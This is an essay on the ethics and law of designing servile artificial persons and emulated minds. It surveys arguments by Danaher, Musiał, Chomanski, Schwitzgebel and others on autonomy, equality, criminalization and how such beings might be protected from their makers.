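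A designed AI could judge its values, but only by the standards its makers installed with them. Ronald has a milder version of this problem because his upbringing will influence his judgement, but so will his schoolfriends and a temperament that his parents mostly didn't choose.

### The Habermasian objection

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas opposed the genetic enhancement of children because he thought it would damage their autonomy and their equality with other people. In 2017, Musiał used this idea against Petersen, who sees no important difference between programming a person and conceiving and raising one. John Danaher, the philosopher who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out Musiał's argument and disputes much of it.

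Musiał first points out that parents, unlike programmers, usually deal with a child who can answer back. He adds that an expectation built in beforehand is much harder to reject.

Ordinary genes are also hard to reject, so Musiał also appeals to intention. Danaher is shorter than he would like to be, but his parents didn't choose his height. If they had, he would know that he was living up to somebody else's expectations.

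Danaher doubts that this makes anyone less free. Evolution and culture shape our desires whether or not we can name someone responsible, and a desire doesn't become more our own because its causes are too complex to trace. He even suggests that learning someone meant you to be as you are might be more reassuring than attributing it to luck.

He is right that being able to name a desire's cause doesn't make the desire less free. But it can affect people's relationships. A man whose parents chose to make him short so that he could ride the family's racehorses might be no less free than Danaher, but he would have a grievance against his parents that Danaher doesn't have.

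Musiał's point about equality captures this better. He thinks people can regard each other as equals only if none of them has decided what another will be. Others might rank a designed person below themselves because it exists to serve an end they chose, or it might feel inferior. Danaher raises the objection that religious believers already think God designed them. But they think God designed everyone, so this doesn't place any human above another. APs would live alongside humans nobody had designed, including their own designers.

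Danaher accepts that an AP could be disturbed to learn that its makers had built it to love ironing, and that its sense of autonomy and equality might suffer. He thinks the problem disappears if the designers instead give it greater intelligence, foresight and imagination and let it decide how to use them. Ordinary humans might then feel at a disadvantage. The distinction between instilling a particular desire and giving general abilities seems better than the one between children and machines. Under it, the McDonalds are open to the same objection as the makers of the ironing robot, but parents who choose a good memory for their child are not.

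Danaher also suggests that if we could design people, we could probably reprogram them, so an AP that disliked its purpose could have it removed. This would do little for an AP designed to love ironing, because it would first have to want to lose that love, and its designers have made that unlikely. It would also need access to the technology, which might belong to the company that built it. Danaher acknowledges that the problem could remain if designers kept control over the AP's life.

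### When the parent is a company

Human parents are seldom much like OpenMind. One contrast Bradley and Saad draw with procreation is that OpenMind, a company, creates Emma for instrumental reasons. Its insiders sincerely hope that sims will end human wage labour and help people live much longer, but Emma is a means to those ends.

That alone doesn't separate companies from parents, who have long had children to work the land or look after them in old age. But most parents also come to love the child, and other people think badly of them if they don't, while nobody expects a company to love its product. Parents also lose most of their power as the child grows up, whereas OpenMind could keep modifying Emma for as long as it runs her.

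Emma also differs from a designer child in how she is made. OpenMind must run the equivalent of several million years of biological processing before her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or in psychosis. She plausibly has experiences and emotions by then, and it takes about another million years' worth of trial and error before she thinks coherently. A couple who could have a child only by putting it through anything like this should not try, even if the child ended up glad to be alive. This objection would not apply to an AP that worked properly the first time.

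Bradley and Saad argue that there is a strong presumption against creating minds like Emma's and then aligning them (making their goals match ours), and that we should wait until we have resolved the ethical problems. They don't predict that a typical sim would suffer everything Emma does. Like Chomanski, they allow that an act can be wrong without harming anyone. Their example is taking an undue moral risk that happens to turn out well. Judging that act wrong doesn't require any view about the risk-taker's character.

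The McDonalds also have only one son, while a company could copy a finished mind as often as it liked and sell the copies' labour cheaply. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, argues that designing a class of delighted servants would be ethically equivalent to creating a master race and a race of slaves. Petersen would object to the word "slaves", since nobody forces these servants to work. Musiał's worry about equality still becomes more serious as the number of servants grows. One obedient farm boy is unlikely to change how people think about farm boys, but if every family in the district bought the obedience gene and hired out its children, even people who had sided with the McDonalds against Denny might want the law to intervene.

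## From moral wrong to law and institutions

In his 2023 article, Chomanski grants that it may well be immoral to build servile APs, and argues that the state should generally allow it anyway. His first argument relies on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets the state use force against people only to stop them from harming others:

1. Criminal law has no purpose except to stop people from harming others.
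2. Creating servile APs harms neither the APs nor anyone else.
3. Therefore the state should not criminalize the creation of servile APs.

Premise 2 relies on the non-identity problem, and the same reasoning would excuse far worse designs. Suppose a company gave its APs a permanent toothache because customers were moved by servants who bore pain without complaint. If the APs' lives were still worth living, and the company would otherwise have built different APs or none, then on this reasoning it harmed nobody, and the law would have to allow it. Hardly anyone would accept that. Either an act can harm someone without leaving them worse off, or criminal law has purposes besides preventing harm.

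Chomanski also makes the stronger claim that the state should permit servile design even if one or both of this argument's premises are false. He defends this claim by comparing designers with people whose wrongs few of us would want to punish.

### The professor and the student

Suppose designers do harm APs by dictating their life plans, as Walker thought. Chomanski answers that not every harm of this kind belongs in a criminal court. A mother might raise her child so single-mindedly to be a concert pianist that any other path would cost the child dearly. She may be acting wrongly, but we wouldn't prosecute her. (He thinks we might if she were raising an alcoholic.) He then describes a philosophy professor in four cases:

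- **U1.** A gifted student asks for career advice. The professor wants an intellectual heir, so he recommends graduate school and "forgets" the philosophy majors he knows who did well in business, law or journalism. She trusts him completely and develops an overwhelming desire to be a philosopher.
- **U2.** He gets the same result by slipping a mind-control pill into her water.
- **U3.** He meets her at the start of her first year, when she has no values that favour one career over another. Over time he instils some, including courage in argument and a high tolerance for turgid prose. Then he gives her the same slanted advice.
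- **U4.** He sends another talented student only to mediocre graduate programmes. The student is happy there, but achieves less than he could have and finds less fulfilment.

Chomanski thinks it would be barbaric to jail the professor for his misguided advice in U1, where he only exploits a weakness in the student's mind. A violent response might be fair in U2, where the pill overrides her mind. Even a pill that improved her reasoning, given so that she would follow the professor's arguments and go to graduate school, would seem worse than bad advice. But Chomanski rejects U2 as a model for servile design, because an unbuilt AP has no mind to override. He offers U3 as a closer match, because there the professor fills a blank that something had to fill anyway.

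In U3, however, the professor shapes only a small part of the student. The student arrives with eighteen years of habits and opinions, and she may notice that the professor is using her. A designer determines everything about the AP, including the standards by which it will later judge its career.

U4 concerns the other alleged harm, wasted potential, and works better. The student clearly could have had a better career, but it is doubtful that a servile AP could have had a different life at all. If we wouldn't jail someone for causing the student's loss, it's hard to justify jailing someone for a loss the AP may not have suffered.

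But we also have reasons to leave the professor alone that don't depend on how badly he behaved. To enforce a law against slanted career advice, the police would have to investigate private conversations, and honest professors would become afraid to recommend anything. Inspectors enforcing a law against servile design could start with the company's specifications. Many states also regulate advice when it is given as a business. An AP company is less like the professor than like a financial adviser, who can lose his licence for steering clients into bad funds to earn a commission.

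### From kidnapping to licensing

As in the McDonalds' farm example, Chomanski tests his intuitions by imagining a kidnapping. A man called Clancy hears about U1 and locks the professor in a utility closet. This example has the same weakness as the earlier one, because Clancy has no more authority to punish than Denny had.

Chomanski uses a second version of the case to support his point that milder penalties also end in force. In this version, Clancy forbids the professor to advise students, "or else", and locks him in a cage when he ignores the ban.

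Suppose the university imposes the ban instead. The dean takes the professor off advising, but he keeps doing it. The dean then dismisses him, and when he refuses to leave his office, two security guards walk him out. Nobody has done anything barbaric. The guards use some force, but only because he won't leave, and they stop using it once he is out the door. Clancy's ban seems monstrous because he has no standing to impose it and because he goes straight to a cage after the first breach.

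A state could restrain an AP company even more gently by having its courts refuse to enforce contracts for the sale of servile APs. This would require no force and would make the business very risky.

Chomanski has reason to welcome such measures, because he recommends nonviolent remedies himself. He imagines a convent whose nuns raise abandoned babies to put everyone else's needs first, and a woman called Rand who breaks in, cages the leaders and gives the children to families she approves of. He thinks Rand should write books against the convent instead. The neighbours could also refuse to deal with it, and the state could withdraw any funding.

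He has also proposed a role for civil liability. According to the abstract of his *Liability for Robots* on PhilPeople, designers' and users' liability for an autonomous machine should depend on how it was made, and its makers should consider its welfare. Someone who agrees with him about prison can therefore still support a substantial role for law.

### Punishing immorality

Legal moralists reject premise 1 because they think an act's immorality can be a reason to punish it even if it harms no one. Chomanski answers two of them, Antony Duff and Steven Wall.

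Duff (2014) holds in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism* that only public wrongs give the state a reason to criminalize. These can include conduct that denies people's moral status, such as certain racist insults. Chomanski doubts that servile design does this, since even Ronald's parents would let him leave the farm. But he argues that even if it does, other considerations can outweigh the reason to punish. Duff also warns in *A Criminal Law for Citizens* that even a decent system of criminal law is coercive and liable to be oppressive, so its ambitions must be modest.

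Duff's emphasis on public wrongs may still count against the company. Duff starts from conduct in civic life rather than from all wrongdoing. The McDonalds, raising their son on their own farm, are at the edge of civic life, while a company that advertises and sells a class of persons built to serve everyone else is well inside it. Someone who follows Duff could therefore support prosecuting the company but not the McDonalds.

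Wall thinks criminal law should promote good character. Chomanski replies that a servile AP can be kind, brave and honest, and that there is nothing base about helping people. The programmers' characters may be worse, but a moralist who cares about the total amount of virtue might find that the servants' virtue outweighs this. This reasoning is odd, because it would let a company offset any amount of vice among its directors by building more virtuous servants.

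His other reply to Wall is more convincing. He imagines Edna, a jaded village schoolteacher who is so haughty and miserable that she puts able children off going to college. They end up with decent lives on their parents' farms, though they might have been happier if they had gone. Edna is a bad teacher, but almost nobody would want her sent to prison for it.

### Extreme servility

Chomanski allows one possible exception, with examples taken from Schwitzgebel and Garza's *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. One is a servant that would gladly die to spare its owner a 1% risk of death, or make itself miserable forever to give the owner slightly more joy. It also endorses whatever political views the owner holds. Schwitzgebel and Garza think its makers have wronged it by giving it far too little self-respect.

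Chomanski agrees that there is something wrong with creating such a being, and he thinks people will disagree about whether to ban it. His own doubts about a ban are mainly practical. If lawmakers forbid a butler that would die to spare its owner a 1% loss of welfare, they must also decide whether to forbid one that would die to prevent a 10% or 50% loss, or a robot that would sacrifice itself for a 15% chance of preventing nuclear war. A court would also have to establish what a given robot would do in such a situation. He suggests a deliberately vague law against "grossly inadequate" self-respect, which communities could interpret differently, perhaps through their courts.

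A less arbitrary starting point is how much the servant values its owner's life relative to its own. A servant that dies to spare its owner a 1% risk of death gives up one life to save, on average, a hundredth of a life, so it treats its owner's life as worth at least a hundred of its own. A servant that considered itself the owner's equal would make the trade only if the owner was otherwise almost certain to die. Human parents and soldiers sometimes give more than an equal exchange would require, so lawmakers could leave generous room for heroism and still ban the hundred-to-one servant. They would need to choose a cutoff in between, as they do when they set speed limits. It would still be difficult to predict the robot's behaviour.

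Letting communities set the threshold creates its own problems. A company could build its servants in the most permissive town and ship them elsewhere. Future owners would help choose the threshold, while many of the APs it was meant to protect would not exist yet. If an AP matters as much as a human, its protection shouldn't depend on where it was built.

### The genie's offer

Whatever the law says about design, a finished mind may remain in its maker's power. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks whether it is permissible to create sims when whoever runs the computer could alter, copy or delete them. He takes his definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person, B, is vulnerable to another, A, if:

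1. B lacks something B needs in order to flourish;
2. B can get it only from A; and
3. A is free to withhold it.

A diabetic on a remote island where one man owns all the insulin meets all three conditions. Chomanski treats each condition as a matter of degree. The diabetic would be less vulnerable if several islanders had insulin to sell, if she needed something less important, or if a law limited the owner's right to refuse her. A sim could depend on a single laboratory for its computer, its surroundings and its continued existence.

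Adults often make themselves vulnerable, for instance by falling in love or boarding a plane, but they usually do so by choice, and they seldom depend on a friend for their survival. A sim never chose its dependence, and it might have an adult's mind yet remain as dependent as a small child for its whole life.

Chomanski then imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise probably never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant an indestructible device that lets a man called Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. In GENIE 1, everyone always does what justice requires, and Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept. In GENIE 2, people are selfish and often enjoy making others suffer, so he thinks both would act wrongly. He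 concludes that whether it is permissible to create sims depends largely on what we can expect people to do with their power over them.

Some philosophers would object even to GENIE 1. In the republican tradition, which Chomanski draws on later in the article, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel whenever he liked. The child is in a similar position, however good Balthasar is. Still, it seems harsh to deny the child a life for this reason alone, especially as a perfectly just Balthasar would lock the controls away for good. Chomanski's judgement about the case is reasonable, but the case is a little too favourable to the scientists. The embryo already exists and loses its chance of a life if Balthasar refuses, but nothing that already exists loses such a chance if the scientists decide not to build a sim.

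### Who guards the sims?

Real people are somewhere between the two worlds, so Chomanski rejects both a total ban on sims and having no rules at all. He wants some way to vet the makers, monitor them and punish those who exploit their sims. This is compatible with his 2023 article, because the law can punish a man for tormenting his servant without punishing whoever made the servant eager to please.

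One way to vet makers would be to license them, as the philosopher Hugh LaFollette proposed for parents. Chomanski fears that interest groups would capture the licensing body, particularly if making sims brought money or prestige. He takes this worry from Christopher Freiman, a critic of parental licensing. But parental licences are unusually dangerous because a government that decides who may have children could use that power against minorities it dislikes, as several did in the twentieth century through forced sterilization. Refusing a laboratory permission to emulate brains is a much smaller intrusion.

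Chomanski doubts that monitoring would work well either. He cites studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from child protection investigations or from laws requiring people to report abuse. He also finds little solid evidence that ethics boards protect the subjects of research. He thinks officials are often selfish or ignorant too, and that most voters would be too inattentive to correct them.

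Chomanski's alternative is a market in which sims could work, earn money and pay private agencies to protect them. An agency that treated its clients badly would lose them to a rival, and each agency would have a reason to look for neglected sims as potential customers. Sims might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes. Chomanski calls these ideas schematic. He admits that governments might instead compete for sim research by weakening their definitions of abuse, and says he isn't sure how to solve that problem.

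Chomanski is harder on existing institutions than on the market. He judges child protection by its results, but nobody has yet run a protection agency for sims, so it has no track record to compare. Such an agency may also fail the sims who need it most.

**Sims that cannot pay.** A sim can't hire an agency unless it can keep its wages and sign contracts. *Debatable AI Persons* lists earning money, spending it and quitting a job among the rights we would have to give AI systems if we treated them as full equals. Full equality might not be necessary. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate, so a state could let sims own property without giving them the vote. But the state would still have to enforce their property rights against their makers, using the same imperfect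 officials Chomanski wanted to avoid relying on.

Even with these rights, many sims might be poor. If a company can copy a good worker whenever it likes, competition could push wages down until they barely cover the cost of running the computer. Public support might also be unaffordable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in How We Get To Next's *When Does an Artificial Intelligence Become a Person* that a society can't both let emulated people copy themselves freely and guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living.

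Makers may also want their investment back before they let a sim go. Chomanski's 2021 article on making APs for profit suggests an arrangement inspired by how sport compensates those who train athletes. On that model, a new employer might pay the maker, as a football club pays the club that trained a young player. The sim then wouldn't have to buy its own freedom, but this would help only sims that somebody else wants to hire.

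Competition protects customers who can leave, but a sim can't leave a computer that its maker controls. The maker could cut off its messages or pause it before it found another agency. It could also let the sim go and secretly keep a copy. Chomanski suggests that agencies would look for hidden laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use, but an agency that found a sim would still have to get it out. If an agency did move the sim to its own computers, it could delete the sim just as the maker could have, unless the law limited what either could do.

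The plan works best for a person who wants to upload their own mind. Chomanski notes that if the sim would be the same person, that person could sign a contract with an agency before the procedure, while they still have a body and a bank account.

Chomanski assumes that sims would want to avoid harm and would pay to do so. He admits that the market probably wouldn't work for the emulated brain of a cat or a dog, which couldn't sign a contract. For these sims, he suggests letting outsiders sue abusive makers and keep part of the damages. This would give people a reason to look for abuse, but also to hope for it, and he thinks insurers might help limit such temptations.

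A servile sim could sign a contract but might not want to. The servant that would burn off its legs to make its owner smile would rather spend its wages on the owner than on an agency. No agency could make money from it, and its designers could ensure this in advance by weakening its concern for itself. The market therefore works only if designers leave that concern intact, which gives the state another reason to forbid extreme servility. Letting outsiders sue might also help, but the servant would probably testify for its owner.
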